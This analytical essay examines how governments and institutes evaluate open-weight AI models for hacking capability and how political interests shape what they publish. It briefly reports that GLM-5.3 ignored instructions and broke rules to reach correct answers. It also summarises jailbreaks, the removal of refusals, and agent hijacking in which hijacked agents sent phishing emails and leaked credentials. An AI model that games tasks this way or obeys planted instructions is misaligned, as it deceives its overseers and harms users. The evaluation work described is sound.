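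Irregular also counts a scenario as completed if the model succeeds only once. AsiaOne reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of the firm's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an openly available model.

### Three completions against two

In December 2026, AISI reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro "matches" the performance of Claude Mythos 5 on three new ranges, which have some of the defences that "The Last Ones" lacks. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes a small corporate network called Doing Life, which has real-time antivirus on every machine and weaker login methods disabled, but still has no human defenders.

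Kimi completed the attack on Doing Life in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten, according to Martin. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once, while Mythos 5 came close but never finished. Neither completed the hardest range, Zero Energy, although OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had.

Ten attempts leave a lot of uncertainty. The exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 7% to 65% for Kimi and 3% to 56% for Mythos 5. A common way to compare two such results is Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often a difference at least this large would arise by chance if both models had the same success rate. Since Mythos 5 had two completions, Kimi would have needed at least eight for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

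"Matches" can therefore mean that AISI found no clear difference between the models, but not that their success rates are close. At success rates of around 25%, it would take about 144 attempts with each model to measure the difference to within 10 percentage points. A successful attack with Kimi cost about $42, so if failed attempts cost about the same, 144 attempts with Kimi would cost roughly $6,000.

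The evidence that the two models match is somewhat stronger than the completions alone suggest. Their results were similar on all three ranges, and the number of steps completed in each attempt is a finer measure than success or failure. Both ran in the same scaffold with the same tools. AISI disabled Mythos 5's safeguards and used Kimi as Moonshot's service provided it, but Kimi refused nothing.

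Defenders can rely more on Kimi's own result than on its comparison with Mythos 5. A model that anyone can download took over a small network with ordinary protections in three of ten attempts. That would matter to them even if Mythos 5's true success rate were twice as high.

### What users can change after release

An evaluator tests a set of weights in one set-up, but users of an open-weight model can change both. The Japanese institute saw how much the set-up can matter when it first ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench and the model scored 3.8%, compared with 17.5% for GLM-5.2.

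The logs showed that GLM-5.3 never called the scoring tool in 32 of the 41 tasks, so any exploit it wrote there earned nothing. The institute then changed three settings at once. The scaffold now sent the model's earlier reasoning back to it, kept the reasoning it received in the context, and explicitly requested reasoning mode. With the weights unchanged, GLM-5.3's score rose to 52.1% and GLM-5.2's to 21.0%. The institute couldn't determine how much each change contributed.

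If nobody had read the logs, GLM-5.3 would have looked less dangerous than the model it replaced. A score that the model achieves without cheating or memorised answers is a lower bound on what users can get from the weights, but only if they run the model at least as well as the evaluator did. For example, a beginner who repeated the institute's first set-up would still get 3.8%.

Users can get better performance from a model by building better scaffolds, or by combining models that approach tasks differently, as Lebovic did with DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.1. They can also train the weights further. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, which is training on particular tasks after a model has learned from a large body of text. K3.1 Pro was released about 100 days after K3 and scored 61.2% on Moonshot's own benchmark of long coding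 tasks, up from K3's 55.95%.

The two models ran on different ranges in the UK tests, so those tests don't directly measure how much hacking skill the extra training added. But K3.1 Pro shows that further training could still substantially improve the weights Moonshot published in the summer. Another organisation could have done such training too, though it would have been expensive. Moonshot calls K3.1 Pro a "3T-class" model, meaning it has roughly 3 trillion weights. Even at 4 bits per weight, these take up about 1.5 terabytes, so a criminal with one rented server is unlikely to repeat Moonshot's work.

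Removing safeguards takes much less effort than adding skills. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 might resist jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's trained refusals, better than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested, but users who host the model themselves can remove the refusals. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. This result comes from Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but it is consistent with the UK tests, in which neither Kimi K3 nor K3.1 Pro needed a jailbreak.

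A developer can try to leave dangerous skills out of the weights instead. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports Moonshot's claim that it did this by cutting hacking data before it published the weights. The model's completions on AISI's ranges show that a good deal of hacking skill remained. Nobody outside Moonshot can say how much effect the cut had without testing a version trained on the full data. Someone with suitable data could also train some of the missing skill back in.

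### Estimating the ceiling

To find out how dangerous the weights could become, an evaluator has to try to make them more dangerous. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) calls the method malicious fine-tuning. The researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in cybersecurity and biology, the two fields where they were most concerned about misuse.

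For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model with reinforcement learning on hacking challenges in which it could write and run code. For biology, they chose tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web during training. They then compared the model's results with those of other open-weight and closed-weight models.

Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed-weight o3, which was below the level that OpenAI's safety framework classes as "High" risk in either field. The modified gpt-oss might have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

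The study comes closer than an ordinary benchmark score to answering the question a government has about an open-weight release. But its estimate is only the best result one team achieved with the training methods and data it had in 2025, and a later team with better methods could exceed it. OpenAI also had an interest in releasing the model. A small gain for gpt-oss doesn't imply a small gain for GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, which started from different weights.

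Comparing a new model with other open-weight models is a sensible way to judge one release, because attackers gain little from a model that is no more capable than those they can already download. But if each developer releases a model slightly more capable than the last, every release can pass this test while the total risk keeps growing.

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 included no malicious fine-tuning, and AISI said it hadn't needed to modify K3.1 Pro. A government could add such training to its tests of the few models that lead their field. This would take longer than running a benchmark, but the evaluator already has the weights, and the result would stay useful for longer than a release-time rank.

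### From capability to harm

Even an accurate ceiling wouldn't predict damage. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that sceptics note GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet no cyber catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. This is fair evidence that a high score doesn't lead directly to disaster. It is weaker evidence about GLM-5.3 or K3.1 Pro, because OpenAI can filter requests to GPT-5.5 and ban users, but nobody can do that for downloaded weights.

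The Japanese institute cites reports of attackers who installed open-weight models in cloud accounts they had taken over. These cases don't show how much the models helped, since the attackers had already broken into the accounts. Uplift is how much more people can do with a model than with the tools they had before. Measuring it takes an experiment comparing people who have the model with people who don't. According to NIST, CAISSI is taking public comments on draft guidance for such studies until February 22, 2027.

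Defenders gain from the same skills. eWeek reports that Z.ai launched a ledger of 2,436 flaws identified in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. The Decoder describes how Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend off an attempted break-in by OpenAI models. Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends largely on how fast organisations fix the flaws that models find, and no model benchmark measures that speed.

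AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the closed-weight frontier by 4 to 7 months. It sees the estimate's main practical use as showing how much time there is to prepare. Martin reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects today's closed-weight frontier capabilities to be available in open-weight models in 2027. An organisation can act on this forecast without knowing which open-weight model ranks first.

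The Japanese institute suggests using the results task by task. If a new model can exploit a flaw that its predecessor couldn't, a company would check whether it runs the affected software, whether outsiders can reach that software and whether the fix is installed. It would weigh these findings alongside existing severity ratings and lists of flaws that attackers already use. The institute hasn't tested whether this improves companies' decisions, and it warns against postponing a fix just because a model failed to exploit the flaw.

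### What a rank omits for ordinary users

Most people choose an open-weight model for ordinary work, where the software around the model can matter more than its rank. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reports that GLM-5.2 scored 39% on a test by the security firm Semgrep of finding one kind of access-control flaw. The measure, F1, penalises both missed flaws and false alarms. Two set-ups of Anthropic's Claude Code scored 37% and 28%, while Semgrep's purpose-built system scored 53% to 61%. A company that picked GLM-5.2 for its two-point lead over the better Claude Code set-up would have missed a much larger gain from better tools.

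Price doesn't follow rank either. A full run of "The Last Ones" cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and the two models got about equally far. In the Japanese tests, GLM-5.3 used more tokens than Opus 4.8 to reach its first milestone but cost about half as much, $3.70 against $7.26, because its tokens are cheaper. However, GLM-5.3 took more than 74 hours on the 41 tasks, an average of nearly two hours each.

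A cheaper model can still cost more if it makes more mistakes. Suppose a hypothetical model A solves 80% of tasks at $6 per attempt, and model B solves 75% at $0.60. If a program can spot every failure at no cost, a solved task costs $7.50 on average with A and $0.80 with B. If nobody spots the failures and each one does $500 of damage, the expected cost per task is $106 with A and about $126 with B. The best choice depends on how easily the user can check the work.

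The kind of mistake a model makes also matters. AsiaOne reports that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in Irregular's separate tests, and *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how it broke the rules to get answers right. A benchmark that checks only the final answer would give those answers full marks. A company giving a model access to its files might prefer one that scored lower but followed instructions.

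## What a government's position as evaluator does to the result

CAISI didn't need Z.ai's permission to test GLM-5.2, because the weights were on a public website. It was independent of the developer, but it belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which has a stake in the result because it wants American AI companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones.

An evaluator is independent of the developer if the developer can't influence the tests or the report. It is independent of its sponsor if whoever funds it has no stake in the outcome, or can't act on that stake. Both kinds of independence matter less when a result is reproducible, meaning outsiders can repeat the test and check the score.

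CAISI and UK AISI are largely independent of open-weight developers. Once the weights are public, a developer can't refuse a test, attach conditions or supply a special version. The institutes depend much more on American companies, because they need a developer's help to test a closed-weight model with its filters off. CAISI's agreements with these companies are voluntary. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), they cover Google, Microsoft and xAI, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose older agreements CAISI has renegotiated. *US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that the government didn't disclose the terms. A harsh report on a Claude or GPT model could make its developer less willing to cooperate, whereas CAISI loses nothing by publishing one on GLM-5.2.

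CAISI has little protection from the government that sponsors it. No law sets out its responsibilities, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that investigates the Chinese Communist Party. None of this shows that anyone changed a score, but a director who can be removed after four days is in a weak position to publish unwelcome results.

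Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. UK AISI isn't independent of its government either, since its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. However, Britain probably has less at stake in whether an American or a Chinese company ranks first.

### CAISI's mandate

The centre's page at NIST lists duties that can conflict. The centre is the AI industry's main contact in government and makes voluntary testing agreements with developers. It leads unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses American and "adversary" systems, the use of foreign systems, and the state of international competition. Abroad, it represents US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology and helps "ensure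 U.S. dominance" of international standards.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Khanna quotes, also gave CAISI the more specific task of studying Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with CCP talking points, and publishing the results "as appropriate".

These instructions affect which models CAISI tests and what it tests them for, though they don't specify what scores the testers should find. For example, the plan's censorship instruction covers Chinese models and the Chinese government's talking points, so a model that repeated misleading American talking points would pass such a test.

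### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

CAISI's first big report under this mandate compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. NIST summarised the findings:

- The best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.
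- One American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance across the 13 performance benchmarks.
- Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and leaked login details.
- With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.
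- DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives as the American models.
- Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

Some of these figures changed as they spread. The news site MeriTalk reported that DeepSeek's models cost 35% more than a comparable American model. CAISI's figure was that the American model cost 35% less, which means DeepSeek's cost about 54% more ($1/0.65 = 1.54$). MeriTalk's error therefore made DeepSeek look better than CAISI's figure did.

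Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said CAISI's report made clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that this weakness showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The report itself was much more cautious. According to MeriTalk, it stated that including a model was not a claim of its "superiority over any other model on any specific task or in general", and that the measurements had known methodological limitations.

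Lutnick's claim that "American AI dominates" fits some of the scores. In the table that CAISI published in December 2025, GPT-5 led V3.1 by 33.5 points on the Cybench hacking challenges, but by only 0.8 points on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. Among open-weight models, the claim was wrong. V3.1 beat gpt-oss, the only American open-weight model in the study, on six of the table's eight benchmarks and lost on the two cyber ones.

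Lutnick also treated poor performance as evidence of danger, but doing worse at mathematics doesn't make a model dangerous to rely on. The hijacking result is better evidence for a warning, but it applies only to DeepSeek's models, not to foreign AI in general. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 the next year, none of 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded, and CAISI concluded that the model was probably more robust against such attacks than other open-weight models.

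American officials have found uses for both a large gap and a small one between American and Chinese models, so an American agency does not necessarily want Chinese models to look weak. On July 17, 2026, David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, warned that the US was in danger of losing the AI race because Kimi K3 had come first on a private leaderboard for web design code. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) describes this as part of his argument for light regulation. Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI found the same model far behind the American frontier in hacking. Both results can be true, since the tests measure different skills.

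We can't infer from the sponsor's interests which way a score is likely to be wrong. Several of CAISI's findings favour Chinese companies, including its finding that GLM-5.2 was ahead of every American open-weight model. Political influence is easier to see in which results CAISI chooses to publish.

### What CAISI publishes

The subjects in CAISI's public reports have changed a good deal since 2025.

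| Model and date of publication | Capability | Security or safeguards | Cost | Censorship | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 and V3.1, September 2025 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | cyber only | cyber only | no | no | no |

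CAISI has published no censorship results since December 2025, when it found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of CCP talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. This is odd because the Action Plan asked for such results. In August 2026, Khanna asked Lutnick whether CAISI would test future models for censorship. CAISI is a small agency and may have put its effort elsewhere, but readers can't tell whether it stopped running the test or only stopped publishing the results.

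CAISI doesn't publish comparable reports on American models. All the model assessments in NIST's list of the centre's publications since it was renamed in June 2025 are of Chinese models. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, had published pre-release tests of American models, conducted jointly with its British counterpart. By May 2026 CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to the Miami Herald, but the public had seen only a handful.

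American models appear in the reports as reference points, so readers can work out part of a ranking. In the GLM-5.2 table, Claude Mythos Preview beats GPT-5.5 on five of nine benchmarks and loses on four, but CAISI drew no conclusion about which was more capable. Readers can't make even this comparison from the joint report on Kimi K3. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) notes that the two institutes averaged the top American models' scores without naming the models. On ExploitBench, their average was 76.2%, while the highest score in the GLM-5.2 report was 57.2%. The unnamed group must have included stronger models or been run in a set-up that brought out more of their capability, but outsiders can't check which.

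In June 2026, White House officials had CAISI pause its reports while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified process for testing the cyber skills of advanced models. The NSA's director decides when to share results with developers and researchers, according to *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from Senator Ted Budd's office.

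Budd, a Republican, defended CAISI's public work, arguing that open findings help other researchers and that the DeepSeek report had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 assessment on July 17, about five weeks after the reported pause, and the models it assessed later were also Chinese. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but didn't release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The advocacy group Protect Democracy obtained 132 pages of records about the framework, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) described the result as only "very partly" revealing.

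There are reasons for some of this secrecy. Companies share unreleased models in confidence, and details of how a model attacks a network could help criminals. But a benchmark score reveals little about how an attack works, and CAISI already publishes such scores for American models when it compares them with a Chinese model. It could publish an assessment of a released American model in the same format.

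### Secret benchmarks

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford, who makes open models without built-in refusals, calls CAISI's September 2025 report a "political hit piece". Hartford objects that CAISI used private benchmarks nobody else can reproduce, left out other open models, tested for Chinese but not American bias, and raised security fears without evidence of any back door in the weights.

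The complaint about open models is partly wrong, because CAISI included gpt-oss, though it left out Meta's Llama and France's Mistral. The complaint about bias is correct but narrow. CAISI asked the American models the same questions, so its comparison is fair for CCP narratives, but it can't show which model is more politically biased overall. On back doors, the published findings concern hijacking and jailbreaking, which also affect people who run the weights on their own computers.

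Secrecy is harder to judge, because it protects a benchmark from contamination but also keeps outsiders from checking the results. In the GLM-5.2 report, this affects the capability ranking only slightly, since eight of the nine benchmarks in the table are public. The security and safeguards findings depend much more on private tests. The hijacking benchmark, the malicious cyber requests and the sensitive biology questions are all private, and the only public tasks in those two sections are ten from ExploitBench. These findings are the hardest for outsiders to check, although they would most influence a company's decision to avoid a Chinese model.

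A government could also choose its benchmarks after seeing which ones make a rival look bad. CAISI says it committed to its overall suite for DeepSeek V4 Pro in advance. That is good practice, but readers can't verify it, and the suite changed before the next report. CAISI could prove such a commitment by publishing a hash of its task files and analysis plan before a model comes out. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that doesn't reveal the files' contents. If CAISI later showed the files to an auditor, a matching hash would prove that nobody had altered them.

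Brand and Lambert (2026) make a narrower criticism of the V4 result in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, arguing that most of V4's gap comes from three benchmarks. These are CTF-Archive, whose score is partly estimated; PortBench, which is private; and ARC-AGI-2, which CAISI scored differently from the public leaderboard. On Epoch AI's index, by contrast, the gap between open and closed models has stayed at roughly three to seven months since DeepSeek R1.

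The published scores support their point about the three benchmarks. With CAISI's equal domain weights, GPT-5.5 leads V4 by an average of 20 points. The three benchmarks account for about 18 of those points, or 89%, and the other six account for about two.

The gap may still be real despite that concentration. The three mathematics sets and GPQA Diamond are too close to saturation to show a large difference. But SWE-Bench Verified and FrontierScience still leave room for improvement, and GPT-5.5 leads on them by only 7 and 5 points. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag therefore depends heavily on whether hacking challenges, program rewriting and visual puzzles represent capability in general. Lambert believes closed models are further ahead than Brand does.

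### The price of DeepSeek V4 Pro

To judge whether V4 was cheap, CAISI compared it with a single American model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI had excluded the others because they did significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token.

A critic could object that the price rule excludes the models that would make V4 look like a bargain. V4 nearly matches Claude Opus 4.6 on several public benchmarks, but CAISI doesn't report how much a user would save by switching. The savings could be large, since the older Opus 4.5 cost about 45 times as much per task as V4 in UK AISI's cyber tests.

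The rule does suit someone who wants V4's level of ability at the lowest price, because the relevant comparison is then the cheapest American model of that level. CAISI published the rule, and the result still favoured DeepSeek. V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. It also scored at least as high on all eight benchmarks for which CAISI gives both models' scores.

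The method has two weaknesses that don't clearly favour either country. The filter would exclude an American model with a high price per token even if it finished tasks in so few tokens that it cost less overall. CAISI also compared costs only on tasks that both models solved, so the figures leave out money spent on failed attempts. A user who pays for every attempt would need to know the total bill divided by the number of solved tasks.

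The September 2025 report had found the opposite, that an American model was cheaper than DeepSeek's best. An agency that wanted only to discourage people from using Chinese models would have had little reason to publish the newer result.

### What governments can test that others can't

CAISI and UK AISI have tested Claude and GPT models with their filters off. A private firm can't do this with an ordinary account and would need its own agreement with the developer.

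Governments also have specialists who know how real attacks and weapons programmes work. According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, CAISI oversees TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group through which several agencies test models before release. The centre's mandate lets it work with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies. CAISI built some of the private tests in the DeepSeek report with other federal agencies and universities.

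A government's expertise can make a test more realistic, but it can also make the result harder to check. If an intelligence officer says that a model's answer would help someone build a weapon, the officer's reasons may have to stay secret. In software and mathematics, where there are many public tests, a government has less of an advantage over a private evaluator.

Access to a model doesn't guarantee a government evaluator influence or useful results. Transformer notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's report on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, but none that CAISI found.

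### Checks by other governments and private evaluators

Much of the GLM-5.2 evaluation is reproducible. Anyone with a large enough server can download the same weights, run the public benchmarks in the public Inspect package, and use the token budgets and mathematics prompt that CAISI published. But outsiders can't run PortBench, switch off the American models' filters, or repeat the fit of 35 models that produced the overall ranking.

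CAISI could solve the last problem without revealing any private task by publishing a table that gives each task an anonymous number and shows which models solved it. The seven public benchmarks of known size in the July table have 1,156 tasks in total, so a table covering all 35 models would have only about 40,000 entries. Researchers could then change the domain weights, leave out a benchmark or run the paired comparison between GLM-5.2 and V4 that the published averages don't allow. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues that people shouldn't accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" alone. The same standard seems reasonable for a government's ranking of AI models.

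A private evaluation can check CAISI's findings only if it measures the same thing. Axios reports that the security firms Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models at investigating security incidents and finding flaws. CAISI found it significantly less capable than the strongest American models. The firms and CAISI used different tasks and tools, so neither result refutes the other. Outsiders could check PortBench only if CAISI let a trusted group run it under a promise of secrecy.

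Tests by two governments can help in a similar way, but a joint report is a weaker check than two separate ones. UK AISI and CAISI published one set of findings on Kimi K3. If each had run the same test separately and published its score before seeing the other's, the difference between the scores would have shown how much the result depended on the team. Common rules would make such comparisons easier. According to NIST, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, through which national institutes cooperate, has published a list of key practices and open questions. Agreed practices leave an evaluator less freedom to change its set-up after a disappointing result, but they can't replace publishing the results.

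Japan's AI Safety Institute separately scored GLM-5.2 at 21.0% on ExploitBench, close to CAISI's 21.4%. But it scored Opus 4.8 at 32.6%, compared with CAISI's 38.1%, so the American model led by 11.6 points in the Japanese test and 16.7 in CAISI's. The Japanese result is good evidence that CAISI didn't invent GLM-5.2's low score, although Japan is an American ally with its own reasons to worry about Chinese AI.

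A Chinese government evaluation with published methods would be a stronger check on political bias. Chinese official sources have mostly publicised praise. The Beijing government's praise for GLM-5.2, for example, relied on unnamed tests. Four days after Kimi K3's launch, the state newspaper China Daily published *Kimi K3 gets high evaluation scores* (2026). Like Sacks' warning, high scores elsewhere don't contradict the joint report's low score for hacking. To settle whether the evaluator's nationality affects the results, a Chinese institute and CAISI would need to run the same tasks on the same published weights.

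### How rankings enter policy

Before CAISI published its estimates, American lawmakers had little evidence about the size of the American lead in AI. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP in April 2025, opened with an unnamed AI executive's remark that the lead was "closer to three months" than 18. A government measurement with error bars and a published method is much better evidence than that remark, even if its benchmarks are open to argument.

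The same committee and the House Homeland Security Committee used CAISI's work in a joint report of November 20, 2026, on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. In the foreword, the two chairmen compare these models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. The recommendations include building American alternatives, tracking which models companies use, and punishing developers who copy American models' outputs.

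The chairmen cite NIST's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, and conclude that it's no longer safe to assume a six-month American lead in areas such as cybersecurity. NIST's ranking can't support that conclusion by itself, because first place among open-weight models doesn't show how far GLM-5.3 is behind closed ones. The chairmen's evidence on that gap comes from Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, which reported that GLM-5.3 could build exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. The conclusion is still reasonable for cybersecurity, because UK AISI had already put the lower end of the gap at four months.

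Qualifications also get lost as a finding moves from one document to another. CAISI's July 17 report calls GLM-5.2 "probably" the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release. The joint report with UK AISI six days later calls it "the most cyber-capable open-weight model as of June 2026". UK AISI's own tests may have justified the extra confidence, but neither institute explained the change.

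The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish national-security assessments of major Chinese models much sooner, within 72 hours of release, according to the Chinese translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026). The assessments would cover weaknesses such as jailbreaks and agent hijacking. The translation's introduction says that the report reflects an American viewpoint, not objective fact, and that its security arguments serve to lobby for action against China. Fast assessments full of mistakes would make that charge easier to believe.

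CAISI published its report on Kimi K2 Thinking 36 days after release and its report on GLM-5.2 after 31. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 took seven days but covered only a few cyber tests, partly because of the model's hosting set-up. A 72-hour limit would allow less than half of those seven days.

In the Japanese tests of GLM-5.3, ExploitBench alone took more than 74 hours, so an evaluator would have to run many tasks at once to meet a deadline. The institute's first score was 3.8%, before anyone had read the logs and corrected the settings. An agency that had to publish that score might have told the public that the most capable open-weight hacking model yet was nearly harmless.

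Jailbreak tests suit a short deadline better. CAISI's cyber set has 30 malicious requests and 30 public jailbreaks, so trying every combination takes only 900 prompts. But these results matter less to an attacker using an open-weight model, because the attacker can remove its refusals. Hijacking tests are more useful in the first week, because companies need to know before adopting a model whether it is safe to connect to their email.

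CAISI could therefore publish hijacking results within days and wait several weeks before ranking a model's capabilities. If a government needs an early warning about a model's hacking skills, publishing a range with a list of the remaining tests and a date for the full report would be more honest than publishing a rank.
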